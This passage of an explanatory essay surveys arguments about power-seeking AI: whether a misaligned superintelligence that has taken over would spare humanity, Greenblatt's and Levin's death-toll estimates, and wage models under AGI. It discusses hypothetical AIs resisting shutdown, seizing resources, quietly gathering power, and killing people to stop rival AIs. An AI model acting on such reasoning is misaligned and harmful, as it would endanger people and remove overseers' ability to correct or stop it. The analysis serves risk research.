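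The theorems also show how many goals favour having more options, but not how much an agent with one of those goals would gain. Suppose that rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent must choose between a set of 1,000 outcomes and a separate set of 2,000. The larger set contains the best outcome two-thirds of the time, but the best outcome in the smaller set is worth 0.9990 on average, compared with 0.9995 in the larger one. On average, even a small loss or risk from choosing the larger set would outweigh the gain. This would not hold for goals in which a few rare outcomes are enormously better than the rest.

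### If an AI's desires were random

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow studied what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do. The abstract of Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence*, reports a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards preserving the agent's current desires. A bias makes a choice more likely than it would otherwise be, but it doesn't mean that nearly every agent would make that choice.

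A small calculation shows how such a bias can arise. An agent can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between outcomes C and D. Its desire for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be very high than a single random number. The coin toss is therefore the best choice only 29% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias.

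For most of Bostrom's list, including survival and resource acquisition, Gallow concludes that we shouldn't give better than even odds that an agent with random desires would choose them. But these models may leave out what makes resources useful. Money lets an agent choose among many outcomes later, whether or not it values money for its own sake. A fair test needs a model that includes those later choices.

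Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reports that Gallow does find a tendency to keep options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. This is a good reason not to assume that more power always means more options, although an AI could take a lot of land and energy and still leave plenty of people.

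Random desires are an unrealistic assumption, because developers train AIs for particular purposes. Gallow's work is most useful against the claim that we can predict dangerous behaviour while assuming almost nothing about an AI's goals.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad, also a philosopher, separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- Power and resources would help to achieve many goals.
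- Many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.
- Many intelligent agents would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad thinks that the case for AI catastrophe needs the last claim and that neither of the others establishes it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He is happy to receive a salary, though, so wanting some money doesn't commit him to taking all he can.

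A misaligned AI would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, because misalignment can be slight. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. For a catastrophe, Thorstad argues, an AI would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that it outweighed this concern. He accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. In one experiment, an AI trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. But he notes that this system was very simple, and he expects AIs that learn from a broad range of human writing to make fewer such mistakes.

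Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research. This is decent evidence that language models understand what is wrong with the plan, but not that a more powerful AI would act on that understanding. As Turner points out in his dissertation, an AI may know what we want and still not do it. Experiments that give AI systems a chance to act are a better test of what they would do.

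A small error in an AI's goal could also have large effects if the goal is open-ended. An AI might value extra computing power so little that nobody notices while it runs on one company's servers. But if each additional unit mattered to it as much as the last, the computing power it could get from a whole solar system might outweigh a moderate concern for people. Thorstad is right that this needs its own argument, but the argument doesn't require an AI whose values look monstrous from the start.

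He makes three objections to using the theorems of Turner and colleagues to fill the gap. The most basic is that the theorems address a different question. Resisting shutdown would make an AI that already wanted to disempower humanity harder to stop, but it doesn't explain why an AI would want to. The definition of power doesn't help either, because it covers the ability to achieve any goal, including saving whales.

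Another objection uses an imaginary place called Dreamland, a large network of states that an AI could never leave, where it would do harmless things such as counting sheep. Suppose people could send an AI there instead of shutting it down. If Dreamland were big enough, the theorems would imply that most reward functions favour going there, so developers could make AIs safe by offering them Dreamland. If that seems absurd because the AI would see all those states as much the same, then counting states is not a good way to predict what it would do. This is a strong objection to the counting argument, but not to the idea that an AI with a particular goal in the outside world would want to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland.

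Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would turn him into a robber, but that doesn't mean he is at risk of becoming one. Adding more crimes to his options would increase the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one.

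Turner and Tadepalli partly answer this by pointing out that developers want training methods that can produce AIs for many different tasks, so the same method could produce other sets of goals. But developers don't choose among those sets at random, and a reward given in training may not become the AI's goal. Turner and Tadepalli themselves describe the step from their theorem to real trained AIs as speculation.

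Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoid the problem of counting in their theorem by starting with one agent and its goal. But they get their most alarming result by assuming that the agent is indifferent to people, which is much of what Thorstad wants someone to prove. He addresses their theorem only in a longer version of his paper.

Critics can concede most of this and still reply that Thorstad's last claim is about a wide range of agents, while a single sufficiently powerful AI could be enough for a catastrophe, even if most possible AIs wouldn't go so far. To support this reply, they need evidence about the AIs that developers are likely to build, and can't rely on a general law about intelligent agents.

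### Goals that can be satisfied

How much an AI would gain from what people need depends on how its value changes as its resources grow. Let E be the resources people live on, and let R be everything the AI could get, including E. Compare three AIs:

- The *proportional* AI gets twice as much value from twice the resources. It might want as many paperclips as possible.
- The *logarithmic* AI gets the same benefit from each doubling, so going from one power station to two is worth as much as going from a million to two million.
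- The *fixed-amount* AI wants a certain quantity and has no use for more.

If the proportional AI's value is R/E, taking people's resources always adds 1, however much it already has. The logarithmic AI gains:

ln R − ln(R − E) = −ln(1 − E/R) ≈ E/R

The approximation is accurate when E is a small part of R, so the last billionth of all resources adds about a billionth to the logarithmic AI's value. By comparison, each doubling of resources adds 0.69.

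| AI | Gain from people's resources if they are a thousandth of the total | Gain if they are a billionth |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 0.001 | 0.000000001 |
| Fixed amount, already satisfied | 0 | 0 |

Christiano's argument that abundance would let a tiny preference save people therefore works only for some goals. Suppose the proportional and logarithmic AIs each care about people just enough to spare them when people's resources are a thousandth of the total. If the total then grows a millionfold while people's resources stay the same, the logarithmic AI would gain only a millionth as much as before by taking those resources, so it would readily spare people. The proportional AI would gain as much as before, so it would still be only just willing to spare them.

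A slight risk can also outweigh such a small gain. If taking the last billionth meant more than a 1-in-690-million chance of losing half of everything, the logarithmic AI would do better to leave it. The proportional AI is almost as cautious, with a threshold of 1 in 500 million.

They differ more when much of the total is at stake. Suppose an AI holds 1% of all resources and could try to seize the rest, but would be left with only a billionth of the total if it failed. The proportional AI would gamble if its chance of success were above about 1%, while the logarithmic AI would need about 78%. The abstract of Shulman (2010), *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, similarly says that when AIs might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it, their choice depends on how much they expect to gain from aggression compared with cooperation, so a lower chance of winning makes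 aggression less attractive.

People would start with much more than a billionth of the resources, however. If an AI couldn't yet leave Earth and people held half of everything within its reach, taking their half would add 0.69 to the logarithmic AI's value, hundreds of millions of times as much as taking the last billionth would. Diminishing returns protect people much better once an AI has expanded into space, or if it is patient enough to wait until it can.

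Diminishing returns also don't remove the motive to kill as a precaution. Suppose the logarithmic AI saw a one-in-a-million chance that people would someday take half its resources. It would gain about 700 times as much by removing that danger as by taking the last billionth. It might be able to remove the danger without killing anyone, for instance by preventing people from building a rival, but diminishing returns wouldn't guarantee that it chose a nonlethal method.

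An AI with a limited goal can still find a use for more resources after meeting it. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that it had counted correctly, and keep checking forever. It would do so only if it had nothing better to do and checking had no downside it cared about. If the chance of a mistake were one in ten at first and each check made it ten times smaller, after eight checks it would be one in a billion. Another check would be worth less than a billionth as much as achieving the goal, so even a slight reluctance to use people's resources would stop it.

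### Would a satisfied AI stay satisfied?

Yudkowsky doesn't think satiable goals offer much hope. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he gives several reasons why superintelligences probably wouldn't all stop at a few gigawatts of sunlight.

An easily satisfied AI might build another AI that is much harder to satisfy. Yudkowsky argues that a lazy AI could build a successor that never stops, much as a very lazy person might want hard-working genies as servants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise the same problem with *satisficers*, agents that accept any plan that passes some threshold, because building a tireless maximiser could be one such plan. This is a serious problem for designers, who can't rely on a threshold alone to exclude dangerous plans.

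But the AI won't necessarily choose a plan just because it is acceptable. An easier plan might also be acceptable, and a powerful successor could turn against its maker. The reply is even weaker against the logarithmic AI, which isn't a satisficer. That AI always prefers more resources but values each additional unit less, so a successor that risked everything for slightly more would serve it badly.

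Yudkowsky also argues that training might give an AI a jumble of a hundred different desires. Most could be modest, but if one of them always did a little better with a little more energy, the AI would still have a reason to enclose the Sun. In symbols, its value might be:

U = B + εR

Here B is the combined value of all the desires that can be satisfied, and ε is a tiny positive number. Once B reaches its maximum, only εR can still grow, so even a very weak desire can determine what the AI does with the rest of the universe.

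This is probably his best argument, because it doesn't need an AI with a single obsessive goal, though it does need a desire with no upper limit and no steeply diminishing returns. It is also compatible with the faint preference that Christiano describes. If one of the hundred desires were a slight fondness for people, worth S, the AI would spare them whenever S was greater than εE, leaving aside any danger they posed. Yudkowsky doesn't expect training to produce that fondness reliably.

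His simplest argument is that AIs that do more are more profitable for the companies that build them. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. If one company stopped trying, others would continue. This argument doesn't depend on any theory of rational agents, and it is a good reason to expect developers to keep making AIs that work hard on difficult problems.

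The argument is less convincing as a prediction that those AIs would want unlimited resources. Yudkowsky compares them to Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn. But Stockfish only considers moves on the board, so it doesn't try to take over more computers the way Omohundro's chess robot would. Companies want AIs that work hard within limits, and they would also consider an AI a failure if it took its owner's electricity without permission.

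That pressure works only on behaviour that developers can see. Yudkowsky observes that an easygoing friend may seem to have no wish to rule the universe, but nobody has offered it to him. An AI's modest behaviour while it has little power is similarly weak evidence of what it would do with much more. If many companies build superintelligences, a single system with an open-ended goal could take whatever resources the others leave unused. The systems satisfied with less would then have a reason to stop it, if only to protect what they already had, but they would have to notice it before it outgrew them.

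## Estimates: what it would cost a superintelligence to leave people alive

How much an AI would need to care about people to spare them depends on how many resources it would give up by doing so. Most writers who have estimated this amount think it would be a tiny share of what a superintelligence could eventually own. They disagree about whether the share being so small would protect anyone.

### Arnault's $77

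In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky estimates that an AI that enclosed the Sun in collectors could leave a hole for the Earth's sunlight and lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy. He compares this with the same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, which is $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it.

Yudkowsky's argument allows for Arnault giving some money away. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a very expensive cookie, but he would do it because he wanted the cookie, and his having $170 billion explains very little. Even if he spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are many more things than that to spend money on. An AI would therefore need a preference for keeping people in particular. Yudkowsky adds that if developers could give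 it one, the solar system wouldn't need to be large, because the 0.8 terawatts that human bodies use is only a fraction of the sunlight falling on Earth.

But the size of the solar system affects how strong that preference would have to be. Human bodies use about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that strikes the Earth, and about one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's whole output. An AI willing to give people a billionth of its energy couldn't feed them if it had only the Earth's sunlight, but it could feed them hundreds of thousands of times over if it had all of the Sun's output.

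### Why the main cost is delay

Sunlight would probably be a small part of what a superintelligence gave up to keep people alive. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on fatalities from AI takeover, thinks the main loss would be time, because keeping people alive would delay the AI's industrial expansion. The AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, then resume. He guesses that the delay would be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. Christiano also thinks it would be closer to a month than a year.

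Moving eight billion people in a month would mean moving about 270 million a day, roughly twenty times as many as the world's airlines carry. The guess makes sense only if the AI already has far more industry than people have today, or builds the shelters where people already live.

To a patient AI, even a year would cost very little. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so a probe that left today could reach only the galaxies now within about 16.6 billion light years, even at almost the speed of light. Each year of waiting shrinks that distance by one light year. Because volume rises with the cube of distance, the share of the reachable universe lost each year is:

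3 × 1/16,600,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Slower probes would reach fewer galaxies, but a delay would reduce that number by the same share. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* gives a similar figure with a rougher argument. The universe is over ten billion years old, so we shouldn't expect it to lose much more than a ten-billionth of its value in a year.

The table converts these shares into the equivalent amounts of Arnault's money. The sunlight row is based on a share of the Sun's output, and the other rows are based on shares of everything the AI could ever reach.

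| What the AI gives up | Share | Out of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| One month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | $2.60 |
| One year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $31 |
| Three years | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $92 |

These figures assume that nobody else is claiming galaxies. If the nearest alien civilisations were instead a billion light years away, expanding at nearly the speed of light and keeping whatever they reached first, a year's delay would mean losing about one part in 300 million, and a month's about one part in 4 billion, or $42.

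Greenblatt also distinguishes between saving people and saving the Earth. An AI with only a faint concern for people might boil the oceans and keep everyone in shelters. To preserve the Earth as well, it would have to do more of its growing in space, which he thinks would delay it by less than three years and probably less than one. It would still give up less than a billionth of its resources. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer simulations, or *uploads*, might require only a trillionth. But the AI would still have to pause to collect and scan people, so he doesn't expect uploads to save much time.

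Once the expansion was over, keeping people alive would take a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay that expects people to survive but lose nearly all of the future, about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. If each has 100 billion stars, delaying the expansion by a month would lose the equivalent of 6 billion stars, compared with one star for leaving people the Sun forever.

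### Soares and Christiano

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that burning the biosphere would give an AI extra energy early on, so its probes could leave sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise have moved too far away. Living things hold about ten days' worth of sunlight. If burning them let the whole expansion happen ten days earlier, the AI would gain about five trillionths of the reachable universe, or the equivalent of about two billion stars.

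In his reply, Christiano says the energy in the biosphere is negligible even compared with the loss from a month's delay. He guesses that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing people. His guess is compatible with Soares's argument, because an AI that didn't care about people at all would still take two billion stars, while one willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people would leave them alone.

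Christiano therefore thinks Soares should have asked whether an AI would care about people even slightly, whether for or against them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend more than that on many causes. He expects AIs' preferences to be messy too, and knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that could make us confident they wouldn't care at all. He can imagine the chance that they would care a little being as low as 50%, but not 10%. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and complains that Soares hasn't explained why it is that high rather than 1%.

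Soares answered that his essay covered only what a completely indifferent AI would do. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling people. But he says such an AI might replace people with something it liked better, much as people who wanted to preserve nature might redesign it to end wild animals' suffering. He also acknowledged that an AI might keep records of people's brains to sell to aliens. In *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Yudkowsky still treat survival as possible but overwhelmingly unlikely.

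This exchange leaves open what it means to care "a tiny bit". One reader of the Redwood Research post pointed out that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, but still give up the people for a few billion extra stars.

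Greenblatt replied that this isn't the kind of caring he has in mind. He means that the AI would give up a small fraction of its resources for people however rich it turned out to be. The difference is easy to see with numbers:

- An AI that values humanity as much as a million stars won't wait a month for it, because waiting costs 6 billion stars.
- An AI that would give up a billionth of everything for humanity is willing to pay 400 billion stars, so it will wait.

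If an AI would give up only a fixed amount of resources to keep people alive, a bigger universe makes things worse for people, because the AI loses more by waiting. The abundance that reassures sceptics helps only if the amount the AI would give up grows with the amount it has.

Greenblatt thinks generosity of this kind is fairly natural. He says even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics answer that people think this way because they are bad at grasping large numbers, and that a superintelligence wouldn't be. Another objection is that the AI might care slightly about billions of other things, each with as good a claim to a billionth of its resources. Nobody has much evidence either way, because no AI has yet faced such a choice.

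### Greenblatt's chain of guesses

In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt uses these considerations to estimate probabilities, all assuming that misaligned AIs have already taken over. He calls them low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. He counts someone as dead if an AI changes them against their will into a completely different person, or uploads them in a way they wouldn't accept after thinking it over.

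He starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He puts the chance that such a motive isn't enough at about 20%, but lowers it to 15% because the motive might be strong. Multiplying the 85% chance of a motive by the 85% chance that it is enough gives a 72% chance that people are safe from the industrial expansion. He then lowers the remaining 28% risk to 25%, since some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

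| Outcome, given an AI takeover | Greenblatt's guess |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion kills a large share of people | 25% |
| Industrial expansion kills everyone | 15% |
| A desire to kill or transform people causes many deaths | 8% |
| A desire to kill or transform people causes extinction | 4% |
| The takeover itself kills everyone, if expansion doesn't | 5% |
| Everyone dies, from any cause | about 25% |
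| Average share of people who die | about 50% |

The separate chances of extinction add up to about 23%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, many of them during the takeover. That adds 26 percentage points, bringing the expected share of people who die to roughly 50%.

The result depends mostly on the 85%. In the discussion below the post, Greenblatt puts only about a 35% chance on AIs caring about people for their own sake enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on them. The rest of the 85% comes from the possibility that someone else might give the AI something in return for sparing people. He puts the chance of this at about 75%, provided that the AI is open to such deals and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

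The buyer might be an alien civilisation that the AI expects to meet, or someone it could never contact. Some philosophers think that agents can cooperate without communicating if each can predict what the other would do. They call this *acausal trade*. In Christiano's example, a civilisation that kept control of its own AIs could simulate other AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated their makers, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that really had defeated its makers couldn't be sure that it wasn't in such a simulation, so it might spare people in case it was. Soares says that one argument of this type has looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has examined it.

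If the two motives were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, almost exactly the figure in the original post. Greenblatt accepts that the motives are correlated, because if kindness is rare among AIs, there are probably also fewer kind buyers. The buyers might also want something that does people little good. One reader suggested that aliens could pay more for frozen copies of people, or for a well-run zoo.

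The estimate changes a great deal without the buyers. With a 35% chance of a motive and a 15% chance that the motive fails, people would have only a 30% chance of being safe from industrial expansion. A reader who gave a total of 10–15% to all the reasons an AI might care would get about 10%. The rest of the chain barely matters when the chance of safety is this low, but it matters more when the chance is high, because most of the deaths then come from the takeover.

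Greenblatt became slightly more pessimistic after further thought. He raised the chance that rapid industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity, or do something equally bad to them, to perhaps 35%. He left the chance of something like extinction at about 25%.

### Levin's higher figure

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, responded to these notes in 2026 with a figure of about 89% for the average share of people who would die after an AI takeover. He expects either few deaths or nearly total extinction, with little in between. His probabilities for superintelligence as a whole, including cases where it never takes over, are:

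- a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of people;
- an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%;
- a 29% chance that it kills everyone, or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo.

The 89% follows if takeover happens in all of the last two groups and none of the first, and about half of humanity dies in the middle group. The average is then (29 + 4)/37. On this reading, Levin gives practically no probability to an AI seizing all power and harming almost nobody, which Greenblatt considers quite likely. This disagreement accounts for most of the difference between their estimates.

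Levin's main reason is that people would fight back. He doubts they would stand by while machines boiled the oceans, so unless an AI that began doing this was beaten early, it would have a motive to exterminate its opponents. He also expects defences to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they fill up, and an army can protect civilians until it collapses. Deaths can then rise very quickly.

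He compares a takeover to an air crash. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles kills half the passengers. Similarly, an AI that could kill half of humanity might soon be able to kill everyone many times over. A reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise argues that if an AI valued people slightly less than that essay assumes, they would die out, and if it valued them slightly more, they would get a real share of power.

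However, history has many intermediate outcomes. New Zealand's Māori population fell by more than half and then recovered, and wild mammals have lost most of their biomass but few of their species. Those declines had many causes, and no single actor planned them. An AI in full control could choose more precisely how many people to keep alive, from a few to nearly all. Human resistance would give it a reason to kill people only if that resistance could still threaten it, and Greenblatt assumes this would no longer be possible by the time of the main industrial expansion.

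Levin's last reason is that AIs may not be rational. He argues that when today's systems defy people, they often seem to have slipped into a deluded or malicious persona, and that a superintelligence might do the same. Calculations about distant galaxies would then be a poor guide to its behaviour. This possibility undermines the reassuring estimates more than the alarming ones, since giving up a billionth of the universe to spare people takes some care and planning. Greenblatt's milder version of this worry is that an AI might not get round to sparing people, just as companies and governments almost never get round to their smallest, cheapest priorities.

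### When the cost stops being small

The low estimates assume an AI that is patient, has no rivals and doesn't see people as a threat. If any one of these conditions fails, the estimate can rise by a factor of millions.

#### Impatience

A patient AI values stars it reaches in a billion years as much as stars it reaches tomorrow. An AI that discounts the future by 10% a year would value everything it hopes to achieve about 0.8% less if it all happened a month later. That loss is 500 million times the share of the universe it would lose by waiting. Such an AI would refuse to wait even if it were willing to give up a thousandth of its resources for people, which Greenblatt counts as a strong motive.

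Much weaker impatience would also be dangerous. Greenblatt thinks an AI's tiny motives to spare people could fail once a month's delay loses it much more than a millionth of the value it could otherwise get. A discount rate of about 0.0012% a year is enough to make the loss a millionth, and an AI with that rate would still care half as much about events 58,000 years from now as about events today. Training might easily make AIs more impatient than that, since developers usually want them to finish tasks in minutes or days.

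Greenblatt adds that impatience would make a takeover less likely. If seizing power took several years, an impatient AI would put much less value on what it stood to gain, so it might prefer to accept a deal with people now.

#### Races between AIs

A pause can also leave an AI behind a rival that keeps growing. Suppose two AIs control equal amounts of industry and each doubles its industry every year. If one stops for a month to protect people, it ends up 1 − 2^(−1/12), or about 6%, smaller than the other, and it stays 6% smaller as long as both grow at the same rate. If both grew faster, a month's pause would leave it further behind.

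| Time to double | After a one-month pause | After a one-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 6% smaller | 50% smaller |
| One month | 50% smaller | more than 99.9% smaller |

Christiano fears war between AIs for this reason. If the AIs could agree to pause at the same time and check that the others had done so, none would fall behind, and each would again give up very little by sparing people. Several AIs that all care slightly about people could therefore fail to save anyone just because they don't trust each other.

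Soares doesn't expect long struggles over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily. In that case races would be a smaller danger, but nobody would be left to stop the winner if it cared nothing for people.

#### Killing people to prevent a rival AI

An AI might also worry that people would build a rival if it left them alone. It could try to prevent this by watching everyone closely, but Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing them would be easier than building a surveillance system that clever people couldn't evade.

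Christiano agrees that a weak AI might do this. He thinks a powerful one could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance that people would seriously inconvenience it to well below one in a billion. Another participant in the discussion argued that several superintelligent police for each person would use little energy compared with people's bodies. Even if each person had a minder that used 1,000 watts, the total would be 8 terawatts, less than half the power people use today.

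An AI's patience doesn't help people here, because a patient agent cares far more about safety than speed. Bostrom (2003) calculated that, from a utilitarian point of view, reducing the risk of losing humanity's whole future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. An AI could reason the same way about its own future. If it aimed only to control as much of the universe as possible, a month's delay would be as bad for it as a one-in-66-billion chance of losing everything. It would wait a month for people it liked a little, but only if it were extraordinarily sure that they weren't dangerous.

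Killing people could be risky too, particularly before the AI had won. In the debate on the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt argued that early mass killing might provoke a stronger response, and that an AI could often do better by gathering power quietly. He noted that military coups are surprisingly bloodless. Critics answered that coup leaders need people to govern and foreign countries to trade with, while an AI may need neither. Greenblatt also pointed out that having more rogue AIs makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from something like a pandemic.

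### Would AIs go to space instead?

A superintelligence would give up almost nothing by sparing people if it preferred to be somewhere else. Schmidhuber expects AIs to head for space because most resources are there. In an interview with the consulting firm BCG, he also argued that people shouldn't fear superintelligent AIs because they will be mostly interested in each other, as politicians are in other politicians and frogs in other frogs. People are much smarter than ants but haven't killed them off, and he says all the world's ants still weigh about as much as all the people.

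An AI's lack of interest in people would protect them only from being sought out. The AI could still damage their habitat or compete with them for land, just as people building a car park can destroy an ants' nest without any interest in ants. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber also expects AIs with many different goals, some in conflict with human ones, and thinks that physical resources will help determine which goals let their AIs multiply and become dominant. An AI that left useful resources on Earth untouched would be at a disadvantage in that contest.

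An interest in space wouldn't keep an AI from using the Earth. Soares argues that it could use both and would have to start here, where nearly all the industry is. It would already be using the Earth's land, metal and energy by the time it launched its first rocket.

The Earth might be useful for starting the expansion but unnecessary for the rest. *Space races*, a report on how to settle the universe as fast as possible, cites an earlier calculation that a civilisation could send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy using a small fraction of one solar system. An AI could therefore build its first factories on Earth, move heavy industry elsewhere and still reach everything it wanted. Greenblatt guesses that moving early enough to save the Earth would probably delay the AI by less than a year.

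In the passage quoted by Marginal Revolution, Noah Smith offers two ways to reduce the conflict. One is to let an AI change its own goals. He thinks it could make itself content with what it had, and would then have no use for unlimited water, energy or land. But an AI that wanted more computing power might not want to make this change, because it would judge the change by its current goal, and becoming content would leave it with less computing power than it could otherwise get.

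His other proposal, to speed up the development of space, could help more than he claims. If mines, factories and solar collectors were already running in orbit or on the Moon, an AI would lose much less time by leaving the Earth alone. The time saved would matter little to a patient AI, which would lose only half a billionth of the universe from a three-year delay. It would matter more to an AI that discounts the future by 10% a year, which would lose 9% of the value of its plans from a one-year delay and 25% from a three-year delay. It would also matter more to an AI racing a rival whose industry doubled every year, since it would be half the rival's size after a one-year pause and an eighth after three years.

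The same industry could also make people less safe. If machines in space could repair themselves and make their own chips, an AI there would no longer need anyone on Earth to keep it running and would be much harder to switch off.

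## Economic models: trade, seizure and being priced out

Even an AI that cared nothing for people might let them keep their resources if it gained more by trading with them than by robbing them. Economists have a good argument that very unequal partners can both gain from trade, and several have applied it to AI. But the argument doesn't guarantee that the weaker partner will keep its land or earn enough to live on.

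### Comparative advantage

A country has a *comparative advantage* in a product if it gives up less of other products to make it than its trading partner does. Two countries can both gain if each specialises in the products where it has a comparative advantage and trades for the rest, even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* gives an example with two imaginary countries.

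| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |

Suppose Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. Now suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Each country gets what it wants, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

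The essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do any work people can. Highly skilled people could do most jobs better than anyone else, but they leave many of those jobs to others because they can't work on an assembly line and in a lecture hall at the same time. An AI with limited computing power would face similar choices.

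However, a gain from trade can be too small to live on. A Sylvanian working alone for ten hours can make six hot dogs with buns, or get between six and seven by trading. If it takes eight to stay alive, the Sylvanian starves even with trade. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law guarantees that there will be enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or that the jobs will pay above any particular level.

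The argument also doesn't show that trade is better for the stronger party than theft. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If Sylvania's land would let Freedonia make the same food in 20 hours instead of 26, taking the land would save six hours. The usual calculation leaves out this option because it assumes both workforces will go on existing, an assumption that didn't hold for farm horses after the tractor.

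Yudkowsky also imagines trying to sell Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if the Oreo were worth that much to Arnault, he could buy one for far less in a shop. Likewise, an AI would give people sunlight in exchange for what they make only if it couldn't get the same things for less, for example by using the sunlight to make them itself.

### Wages when AI can do every job

Past automation has often raised wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) attributes 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to a decline in the *labour share*, the fraction of economic output that goes to workers. It finds that automation reduced workers' share but increased total output enough to raise their wages. The paper estimates that further automation would raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries it examined. But between 1954 and 2019, machines still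 needed people to build and run them.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every job and computing power keeps growing. In the simplest version, output eventually becomes:

Y = v × (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace all human work, and v is the value each unit of computing power produces. A worker earns the value of the computing power their work saves. Wages therefore stay above zero but stop rising with output, and the labour share, H/(Q + H), shrinks towards zero.

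Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the higher figure, eight billion brains would together perform about 10²⁸. If the economy's computers performed 10³⁰, workers would receive less than 1% of all income.

Restrepo explains why comparative advantage wouldn't reserve any essential jobs for people. If AI did only some of the work that growth depends on, the output of that work would keep rising while the output of the rest stayed fixed, and growth would stall. AI therefore ends up doing some of the work in every essential job. People might keep some inessential jobs to themselves, but those would pay less than it would cost to automate them.

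More reassuringly, total wages in his model end up at least as high as before AI, because people could otherwise do better by withdrawing to a zone without AI and working as they used to. But the proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is also scarce, the people in the zone must compete with the AI economy for it. Restrepo expects AI to increase the supply of both. He adds that even if it didn't, wages and land rents together would still rise, and that people own the land. Humanity as a whole does own the land, but that wouldn't help tenants whose rents rose faster than their wages.

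Land is central to Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Barnett guesses that there is about a one-in-three chance of wages falling below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. The argument uses a standard formula for output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Suppose output equals A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1, where A is the level of technology, L is labour (including AI workers), K is capital such as factories and tools, and W is land. If AI multiplies labour and capital by a thousand while land and technology stay the same, wages fall by about half and the rent on each hectare rises about 500-fold. A day's wage then rents only a thousandth as much land as before.

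Better technology can raise the wage again, but in this formula it raises rents by the same proportion, so a day's wage still rents only a thousandth as much land as before. Workers could keep buying food with their wages only if farmers grew far more on each hectare, or if factories made food without farmland.

Barnett thinks rapid innovation could keep wages high for many years, but that they would fall as technology approached its physical limits. In the past, when wages fell too low to live on, workers starved, and the resulting shortage pushed pay back up. If AI could replace the missing workers, wages could fall as low as the cost of running an AI, which could be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

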